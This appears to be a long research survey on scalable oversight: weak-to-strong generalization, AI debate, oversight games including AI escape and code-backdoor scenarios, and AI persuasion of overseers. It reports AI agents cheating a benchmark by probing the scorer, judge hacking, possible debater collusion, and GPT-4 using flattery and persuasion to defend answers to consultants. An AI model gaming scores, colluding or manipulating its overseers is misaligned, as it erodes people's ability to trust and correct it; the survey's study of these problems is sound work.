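If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. The PGR is zero if the student does no better than its supervisor, and negative if it does worse.

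The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the size of the gain and the effect of a wider capability gap depended on the task.

### Language, chess and chatbot replies

The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about matters such as ethics, common sense and whether a text is positive or negative. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when it was very wide. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a larger share, and the largest often recovered more than half. If a wide gap made supervision fail, the share should have fallen as students got larger.

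In chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best move, PGR did fall as the student grew, for any given supervisor. It could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. PGR can't reveal this harm because it compares a student with its supervisor, not with what the student could already do.

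In chess, training through intermediate models worked better than having the small model train the largest ones directly. Burns and colleagues used the small model to train a slightly larger one, which then labeled new puzzles for the next size up, and so on. With two models in between, the largest students kept improving instead of leveling off. This method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the third task.

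In that task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Companies use models trained this way, called reward models, to score a chatbot's answers during training, so this task is the closest of the three to real oversight. Students did worst on it, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the gap was narrow. Letting them first read the conversations, without the ratings, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless the method is improved.

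### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

Training on weak labels pushes a student toward its supervisor's answer even when its own is better. Burns and colleagues countered this with a "confidence loss", which makes the student stand by its own answers more. In ordinary training, the student moves its probability toward the supervisor's. With the confidence loss, it moves toward a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{supervisor's probability} + \alpha \times \text{student's own answer},$$

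where the student's own answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30%, but the student leans toward yes. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value for the largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$. The student grows more confident in its own answer instead of moving down to 30%.

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student can learn the task from the labels before its own answers begin to influence its training. The researchers also set the cutoff so that exactly half of the student's answers count as yes, because half of the correct answers are yes. This is easy for yes-or-no questions, but there is no obvious equivalent for writing a program.

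With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. A plausible explanation is that favoring the student's answers helps more when the student is much more accurate than the supervisor. If the student is right 90% of the time and the supervisor 60%, with independent errors, the student is right in 86% of their disagreements. If the figures are 70% and 65%, it is right in only 56%, and always favoring its answers would reinforce nearly as many mistakes as it avoids.

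### Why a student can beat its teacher

The student is trained to match the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, so even if it can already produce the right answers, there must be a reason it doesn't match every label.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) works out one reason why a strong model can outperform the weak model that trains it, in the case of simple neural networks. In its example, a picture of a dog may show the dog's face, which is easy to learn to recognize, its tail, which is harder, or both. Suppose the weak model can recognize only faces. It correctly labels pictures with both a face and a tail, and from these the strong model learns that tails also go with dogs. When a picture shows only a tail, the weak model guesses. The strong model finds no pattern in these guesses, so it keeps what it learned from the other pictures and labels the tail-only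 pictures correctly.

The proof requires pictures with both features to be much more common than pictures with only the hard one. This requirement would fail if people could judge an AI system's code only when it was short, and short programs never contained the dangerous flaws. Human labels would then teach the system nothing about those flaws.

A more general explanation treats the supervisor's errors as having two parts, one that the student can represent and one that it can't. Suppose the answers are numbers, we measure errors by their squares, and the student is able to represent the truth. In the simplest models the two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem applies. If the supervisor's error is 5, with a part of size 3 that the student can represent and a part of size 4 that it can't, then

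$$5^2 = 3^2 + 4^2.$$

The student picks up only the first part, so its squared error is 9, compared with the supervisor's 25. The squared difference between their predictions is 16, which equals the reduction in error.

Researchers call this disagreement the misfit. Charikar and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024, and Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extended it to more realistic models. Their result has the form

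$$\text{student's error} \leq \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon.$$

Whether a large misfit means a large gain depends on $\epsilon$, since a student that disagreed with its supervisor at random would have a large misfit and be no better. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 25% of questions is therefore 15 percentage points more accurate than the supervisor if it is right in four fifths of those cases, and no more accurate if it is right in half.

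Xu and colleagues show that $\epsilon$ vanishes if the student's answers match the average answers of all the supervisors that could have produced it. Such a student has dropped its own supervisor's peculiarities. In one mathematical example, a large enough student is guaranteed to match this average. Their analysis also favors students that make confident predictions, which may be part of why the confidence loss works. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly find that, in linear models, a strong student filters out noise left over from its teacher's training.

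On this account, a supervisor's accuracy matters less than which mistakes it makes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes two cases in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the supervisor's largest errors are of a kind the student can represent.

Most of these proofs concern models far simpler than a chatbot, but Burns and colleagues found much the same in language models. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with random, unpredictable ones, the student became far more accurate than its training labels, but it barely improved on a supervisor whose answers it could reproduce perfectly. In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

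### Too many labels

If the student improves on its supervisor by failing to fit the wrong labels, more training can undo the improvement. In the reward modeling task, students much stronger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse within their first pass through the data. Oh and colleagues observed the same pattern in their simple networks. The strong model made almost no errors on new pictures while it still disagreed with many of its training labels, but its accuracy fell nearly to the weak model's when it was trained until it matched every label.

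The amount of data matters as well as the length of training. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that in a linear model, a student can beat its teacher even if it has the same capacity and trains in the same way, as long as the number of labels falls within a certain range. The student learns too little from too few labels and inherits the teacher's noise from too many. Extra labels don't always hurt a student with more capacity than its teacher, and in some of their cases they help once the student is large enough. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training a strong model too long on weak labels.

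Collecting more human feedback could eventually make a very capable system worse, and its overseers might not notice. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best moment to stop training. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 10 percentage points compared with stopping when the student agreed most with the weak labels, which is all an overseer without the correct answers could do.

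### What a wider gap does

Later experiments on gap size seem to disagree. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) gave the same 14-billion-parameter student two different supervisors: GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and a much better model with 1.8 billion parameters. The questions covered science (SciQ), the content of a short passage (BoolQ) and everyday situations (CosmosQA).

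| Questions | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | PGR | PGR with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 65% | 78% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 84% | 88% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 65% | 66% | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 79% | 81% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67% | 72% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79% | 81% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

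On SciQ and CosmosQA, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was two to three times as wide with GPT-2 as the supervisor, but PGR barely changed. On BoolQ, PGR was much lower with the wider gap. The confidence loss didn't reliably help most when the gap was wider. On BoolQ, it made GPT-2's student perform worse than GPT-2 itself, presumably because the student hadn't learned the task from such poor labels and then became confident in bad answers.

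A student's results can also get worse while PGR stays steady. On SciQ, the student recovered almost the same share of the gap with either supervisor, but it answered 78% of questions correctly with one and 88% with the other. If PGR stays at 0.5 while the gap grows from 4 points to 30, the shortfall grows from 2 points to 15.

Lang and colleagues did better by training the student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. When it predicted that it could, it learned from its own answer. Otherwise, it relied mainly on the weak label. This gave the highest PGR in all six cases, though PGR was now higher for the narrower gap on all three sets of questions. The method requires correct answers to a separate set of questions, which the student uses to learn to make these predictions.

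*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tested students that were already trained as chatbots, so weak supervision could make them worse. One student with seven billion parameters had an average win rate of 35% on two instruction-following tests. After it trained on answers from a model with three billion parameters, its win rate fell to 23%, about the same as its teacher's. With the confidence loss, it reached only 25%.

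The remedy was to teach the student what the weak model had learned rather than how it usually answers. The weak model was first trained on preferred answers. It then wrote new answers, favoring the words that this training had made more likely. The student's score rose to 53%, above the 38% that the weak model reached after similar training.

With this method, a seven-billion-parameter student gained more from a teacher of its own size than from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The study also found that a seven-billion student with a three-billion teacher gained more than a three-billion student with a 1.5-billion teacher, and attributed the difference to the larger student. But the teacher was larger in that pair too, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

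Some of the disagreement comes from confusing two ways of widening the gap. One is to make the supervisor worse, which nearly always gives a worse student. The other is to keep the same supervisor and make the student better, which is the situation people will face as AI improves. Burns and colleagues tested the second way with an old image classifier, AlexNet, which names the object in a picture correctly 57% of the time. It supervised two newer models whose ceilings were 64% and 75%. The weaker student reached 61%, a PGR of 0.58, and the stronger one reached 64%, a PGR of 0.42. The wider gap produced a better classifier but left more of its ability unused.

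That is probably the most common pattern, but it doesn't always hold. On the language tasks, the share recovered rose as the student improved, while in chess the student's accuracy stopped rising. A company that found the first pattern in its tests could easily find the second on a task it hadn't tested.

### AI agents that improve the method

In April 2026, AI agents achieved a much higher PGR than people had. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a task much like reward modeling, with a half-billion-parameter model supervising a four-billion-parameter one. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, running their own experiments and sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

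Several of their methods relied heavily on knowledge already in the strong model. One (PGR 0.78) estimated how reliable the supervisor was on each question and combined its label with the strong model's prediction. Another (PGR 0.93) searched for a pattern of activity inside the strong model that seemed to track the truth. It also rewarded the model for staying consistent when the order of the answers was switched, so a 70% preference for A over B in one order should be matched by a 30% preference for B over A in the other.

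The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. Some also cheated by changing a single answer, submitting again, and learning the right one from whether the score went up. Others ignored the supervisor and ran the programs that the student was supposed to judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified entries like these.

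The agents' top method also worked on new kinds of questions, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which is the best evidence that they found something real. The runner-up reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on the strong model's untrained answers, which were much poorer in coding. When they applied the method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, they found no significant improvement.

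This is rapid progress on a problem that looked difficult in 2023, but the student was only about eight times the size of its supervisor. Nobody knows whether a PGR of 0.97 is possible when the difference is a millionfold. The agents also needed PGR as a score to optimize, and computing it requires the right answers. People overseeing a system on questions they can't answer would have to choose a method that worked on easier questions and hope that it also worked on the harder ones.

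### When the supervisors are people

The most serious objection is that a strong model may copy people's mistakes more readily than a small model's, because it has learned from so much human writing. Burns and colleagues raised this objection and tested an extreme version of it by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, which made copying trivial. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from 0.8 to about 0.05.

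Real supervisors don't attach their opinions to the question, so this is close to the worst case. A model that gives its supervisor's answers may also still represent better ones internally. Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on weak labels, then fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity. The classifier got 78% of the answers right, more than the weakly trained model itself did. A classifier fitted to the strong model without the weak-label training got 72%. But fitting the classifier required the correct answers, which the overseers of a superhuman system wouldn't have.

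People also make different mistakes than small models do, and experiments suggest that the kind of mistake matters a great deal. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. The student often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but it quickly learned errors that all fell on the longest questions. If people tend to overrate long answers, a model could learn to do the same just as easily. One proposed check is to have third-graders, who would make human mistakes, supervise today's strongest models.

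Overseers could avoid many mistakes by labeling only what they can judge reliably. In chess, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy, correctly labeled puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the harder ones.

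Finally, the strong models may have met many of these tasks before. Simple science questions, for example, are all over the internet, with answers written by people. Knowledge that a model has seen people express may be much easier to draw out than knowledge it worked out for itself. The image experiment partly answers this concern, because its students had learned from unlabeled pictures and still outdid AlexNet. But people can recognize a dog and could have corrected every label. If a system has discovered something that no person knows, its supervisors may not know which question to ask.

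## Can a weaker judge catch a stronger system's errors?

The supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments labeled answers without help. In a debate, two rival systems help the judge, and Irving and colleagues gave theoretical reasons why this should work. Researchers have since tested debate on questions whose answers they know, so they can count how often the judge is right.

Many of these experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one system. The researchers assign that system the right answer to defend half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

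### Stories the judge hasn't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges chose between two possible answers to questions about science fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The debaters were language models that had read the story, and software showed the judge which of their quotations were genuine.

| Judges | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
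|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, but doing the same for the lone adviser made them less accurate. Extra persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were arguing for the right answer, perhaps because the story contained better quotations for that side. The lone adviser, which had no opponent to object to its claims, improved most at arguing for the wrong answer.

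The result for lone advisers may be partly due to a gullible judge. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a researcher who worked on a follow-up study, the judge model accepted their claims about 90% of the time. The follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), led by Samuel Arnesen, used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters to win, and stronger debaters again led to more accurate verdicts. Research on ordinary persuasion also provides some evidence that a lone AI is risky. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), arguing for the truth helped AI models less than it helped human persuaders.

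But the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates lacked only information, which they could have got by reading the story, and the genuine quotations gave them some reliable evidence. Khan and colleagues say that without the quotations, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right. A dental patient is worse off, because he can look at the X-ray and still not know whether the tooth needs a filling.

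### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, everyone saw the same material, and the judge's only disadvantage was usually that it was a weaker model.

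Debate beat the lone adviser throughout, but it clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when there was a hidden article. Otherwise the benefit was small or absent, and more persuasive debaters made little difference. The weakest judge, a seven-billion-parameter model, gained nothing from debate even when there was a hidden article, and it did better alone when there wasn't one.

Debate had an advantage on the questions that matter most for oversight. When a lone adviser could choose which answer to defend, the judge was about as likely to believe a wrong choice as a right one. With an opponent present, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also doubted some of the right ones.

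*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what helps a weaker judge when no information is hidden from it. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and wrong solutions.

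| Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | none detected |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | none detected |

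Debate can help even when the gap is wide. The judge in the first row could solve only one problem in eight, yet it benefited about as much as any other judge. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without testing it.

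A critic who sees no more errors than the judge has nothing to offer, so a capability gap can make the critic's help useful. The judge must still be able to confirm an error once someone points it out. For example, a programmer who would never have found a bug can confirm it by running the program on the input that triggers it.

Judges benefited mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Replies between the two sides added no measurable benefit, so nearly all of it came from the critic's first statement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable overall. The critic could also agree with the solution, which makes this an easier test than one where the opponent must always attack.

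### Experts who settle their own disagreement

On very hard questions, weak judges may do better when stronger models try to resolve their disagreement together instead of debating. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using expert-level questions that two strong models had answered differently. In an ordinary debate, where the models had to stick to their answers, weak judges were right 49.2% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. When the models instead looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers, judges were right 62.1% of the time.

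An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that after the discussion both experts have the right answer in 50% of cases, both have the wrong answer in 20%, and they still disagree in 30%. A judge who accepts whatever they agree on, and tosses a coin when they disagree, is right in 50% + 15% = 65% of cases without understanding anything they said.

The judge is deferring to the experts more than overseeing them. This works well if the experts are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume. If the experts aren't honest, the judge will approve whatever they agree to tell him.

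### Human judges who start out wrong

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people with existing opinions judge claims more accurately or just gives them more reasons to keep those opinions. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, whether specific claims about it were true. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two AI systems debated, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a lone adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both the mainstream and skeptical groups.

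The lone adviser was especially harmful when a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judgments were still right at the end.

But the comparison is hard on lone advisers, because real AI systems are right more than half the time. From Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. If the adviser is right in a share $p$ of cases, the judges' accuracy is therefore about

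$$0.84p + 0.37(1-p).$$

This exceeds debate's 70% once $p$ is above roughly 0.7, so one good adviser may be better than a debate for someone who only wants correct answers. Anyone who also wants to know when the adviser is wrong needs the debate, because those are the cases in which people do badly without one.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a lone adviser left it at around 50%.

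That is encouraging, though 57.6% isn't far above guessing. The groups were also small (the percentages imply about 90 people in one and 80 in the other), and the debate group happened to start lower, so some of its improvement could come from people whose first guess was unlucky. Votes weighted by each judge's confidence reached 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

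AI judges in the same study got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%, about the level of guessing. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge also did better without debate. A judge seems to need some minimum ability before debate does more good than harm, and the ordinary people in these studies seem to have been above that minimum.

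### Debate as a way of training

Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate to train systems. This is a harder test than using debate to answer questions, because training rewards a system for whatever the judge accepts, including convincing mistakes.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, using a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the model it was judging soon overtook it. Without a critic, the judge grew worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as training went on, and the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered

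$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of what the weak judge had cost.

The two-point gain is small, but the lack of a decline is more useful in practice because overseers without the correct answers don't know when to stop training.

When the researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, it became unreliable much faster. Letting the model reply to the critic nearly made up for this, although a reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. More help can therefore sometimes compensate for most of a judge's weakness.

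The critic had to be limited to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Similarly, in the experiments on political persuasion, much of AI's advantage over people came from how much it wrote. But a limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error at length.

In another experiment, the critic learned fairly easily to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was trained on the correct answers, but it learned much more slowly to convince the judge. The stronger party had access to the truth but struggled to get the weaker one to accept it, which is close to the problem Simonton describes for leaders.

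The evidence for debate is better now than it was in 2024. Debate can help people as well as models, can help when nothing is hidden from the judge, and can keep training working as intended for longer. All of this evidence comes from questions with known answers and judges who could at least follow the argument, and nobody has shown that debate works for judges who can't.

### Four games between overseers and the systems they oversee

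These experiments use only a few judges each, so they provide little evidence about how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap widens. Engels and colleagues tried to measure this by playing models of different strengths against each other in four games, in which one side is the overseer and the other tries to get past it.

Each model gets two Elo ratings in each game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the other side. An overseer rated $G$ beats a system rated $H$ with the usual Elo probability, $1/(1+10^{(H-G)/400})$. Engels and colleagues again assume that a model's rating in the game rises with its general rating $g$ (its Chatbot Arena score) only between a floor and a ceiling:

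$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \leq g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \geq g_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope $\alpha$ is the number of points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general rating. Each game has one slope for overseers and another for the systems they oversee.

In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly against them. In Debate, a judge picks between two answers. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for hidden malicious behavior in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

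| Game | Which side gains more from general ability | Overseer's success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer (the debaters' line is flat) | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer (the other line is nearly flat) | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random is right in half of all debates, so the 51.7% success rate in Debate probably means that the judge was catching very little. The rates in the other games are far lower, but a player who acts at random in those games almost never wins.

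In three of the games, overseers gain more from general ability than the systems they oversee, so their steeper slopes help them when both sides improve. At a gap of 400 points the overseer hasn't improved, so the steeper slope doesn't help and it still does badly. This is a particular problem for human overseers, because people aren't getting 400 points better, although AI overseers can.

If the line in Wargames were exactly flat, a stronger system would be no harder to oversee than a weaker one, and the overseer's chance of success would depend only on its own ability. The line is nearly flat, so the 9.4% may reflect how hard the game is for a weak overseer more than how far ahead the other side is.

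### Overseeing in steps

If the gap is too wide for one overseer, a chain of overseers might work. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on. The chain works only if every step succeeds. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. Suppose also that the game favors overseers enough to make the two sides evenly matched despite that gap. The overseer then has a 50% chance of winning if it oversees the final system in a single step.

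Now put a model halfway between them. It is 200 points weaker in the game than the final system, so the first overseer leads it by 200 points and wins 76% of the time. The halfway model then oversees the final system. It is 200 points better at overseeing than the first overseer, so it also leads by 200 points and wins 76% of the time. Both steps succeed with probability $0.76 \times 0.76$, or 57.7%. With three steps, each succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 55.7% of the time.

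If the final system instead starts 400 points ahead in the game, adding a halfway model makes oversight less likely to succeed. A single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. With the halfway model, each overseer is 200 points behind and has a 24% chance of success, so both steps succeed only 5.8% of the time.

For a general gap of $D$ points, a lead of $L$ points in the game and $n$ equal steps, the chance of success is

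$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(L - D + D/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

As the steps get smaller, each pits two models of nearly equal general ability against each other. In the example where the sides start level, an overseer beats an equally capable system 91% of the time, so smaller steps are much safer than one big one, until there are too many of them. In the other example, an overseer beats an equally capable system only half the time, so even the smallest steps are risky, and adding more of them makes it less likely that the overseer wins them all.

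By the same formula, splitting a 400-point gap helps only if an overseer beats an equally capable system at least 73% of the time. A chain of overseers is therefore useful only in games that already favor oversight. Burns and colleagues' chains of intermediate models also had uneven results, helping in chess but hardly at all on the language tasks.

The calculation also treats a won game as proof that the losing model can be trusted with the next step, but catching the hidden player in Mafia doesn't make that player honest. It multiplies the chances of success at each step as if the steps were independent, although models built in the same way may share a blind spot that lets the same error past every overseer in the chain.

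### How far to trust the numbers

The percentages are extrapolated well beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which is far behind today's models. Stronger systems might reach the top of the curve in some games, or be much better at one side of a game than the fitted lines suggest.

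Chatbot Arena ratings depend on which answers users prefer, and people may like a model for its manner as much as its intelligence. The games are also simple, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer. The models played their roles because a prompt told them to. Each of the four sets of debates used only 20 questions, and on one set, more capable judges did hardly any better.

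Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters really oppose each other. Two copies of the same advanced system might do better by agreeing on the result and staging a convincing argument for the judge, which would remove the main reason for having a debate.

The four games leave it unclear whether oversight fails because the gap is wide or because the overseer is weak. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small models on school mathematics with various judges. During training, the judges accepted more and more wrong answers. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to end up accepting fewer wrong answers (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with a judge's lead over the model it was judging was weaker (−0.30) and could be due to chance. In one comparison, the judge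 with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. That judge was also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the two judges were overseeing different models, so the comparison doesn't show why it was fooled sooner.

Wang tested only twelve combinations of model and judge, and so couldn't rule out that the gap between their abilities matters too. If the judge's own ability is what matters, an overseer who is good enough today might remain so as systems improve. But all except one of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they judged, and the largest of those models had 1.5 billion parameters. A far more capable system could find weaknesses in a judge that such small models never would.

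## What happens when the overseer is also being persuaded?

A person who checks an AI system's work usually reads the system's own account of it, so the system can influence its overseer too. Oversight fails when the system succeeds in persuading the overseer to approve a wrong answer.

A gain in influence isn't always a loss for oversight, though. Let $c$ be the share of the system's answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers the overseer approves, and $b$ the share of wrong answers the overseer approves. The share of all answers the overseer approves is then

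$$A = ca + (1-c)b.$$

Here $a$ measures the system's influence, and $a-b$ measures how well the overseer tells right answers from wrong ones. If the system explains its right answers more clearly, $a$ rises and both improve, but if it makes its wrong answers more convincing, $b$ rises and the system gains influence while oversight gets worse. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, for example, Claude's advantage over human partners was mostly in persuading people of wrong answers, so $a-b$ was 50 points with a human partner and 43 with Claude.

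### Consultants who questioned a chatbot

People often check an answer by asking the system to defend it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, examines what happens when they do. Employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that the researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

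When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics that supported it. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologized, flattered the consultant and promised to be more transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, logic and its partnership with the consultant. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* adds that GPT-4 produced large amounts of unrequested data, which could lead people to override their own expert judgment.

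Walsh reports 72 consultants, but Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. Most likely, 244 people did the task and 72 of them tried to check GPT-4's answers. That would mean about 18 prompts per person, which is more plausible than 60. It would also mean that about 70% never challenged the chatbot. In an earlier experiment, described in Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023), BCG analysts noticed that even participants who had been warned that GPT-4 could be wrong didn't challenge what it made up.

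Questioning a system is a useful check only if its response depends on whether it is right. Suppose a consultant thinks a recommendation from GPT-4 has a 60% chance of being right, and that GPT-4, when challenged, stands by 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If it stands by this recommendation, the chance that the recommendation is right rises only to 61%. If GPT-4 instead gave up half of its wrong answers, the chance would rise to 74%. A consultant who came away 90% sure in the first case would be far more confident than GPT-4's response justified.

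The study gives clearer evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how its replies affected people. Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in, and describes no comparison with cases where GPT-4's first answer was right. Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that GPT-4 is a 2023 model and that the business case may not have a correct answer. He also thinks a model told to "validate" its answer will naturally defend it.

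The last objection is partly fair, since "How did you get this figure?" does ask for a justification. But a good analyst who was asked this would sometimes find a mistake. A chatbot that gave in to every challenge would be no better than one that defended every answer, because neither response would show whether the original answer was right.

The researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation and having other AI models criticize the first model's answers. Both give the overseer evidence that the first model didn't write.

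### Model judges and skilled advocates

A second model might also be easy to persuade. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed about every case, so each side had a serious argument. Four models, chosen because some were much more persuasive than others, acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total.

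The judges were 20 language model set-ups, some of which used the same model with more or less reasoning. In each trial, a judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge unaffected by the quality of the advocacy would have sided with each advocate in about half of that advocate's trials.

Every judge favored the stronger advocates to some extent. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. At a 90% win rate, having the two advocates swap sides would change which side won in at least four fifths of cases. The large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) were harder to sway than most, but the strongest advocate still won 66% to 79% of the time with them as judges.

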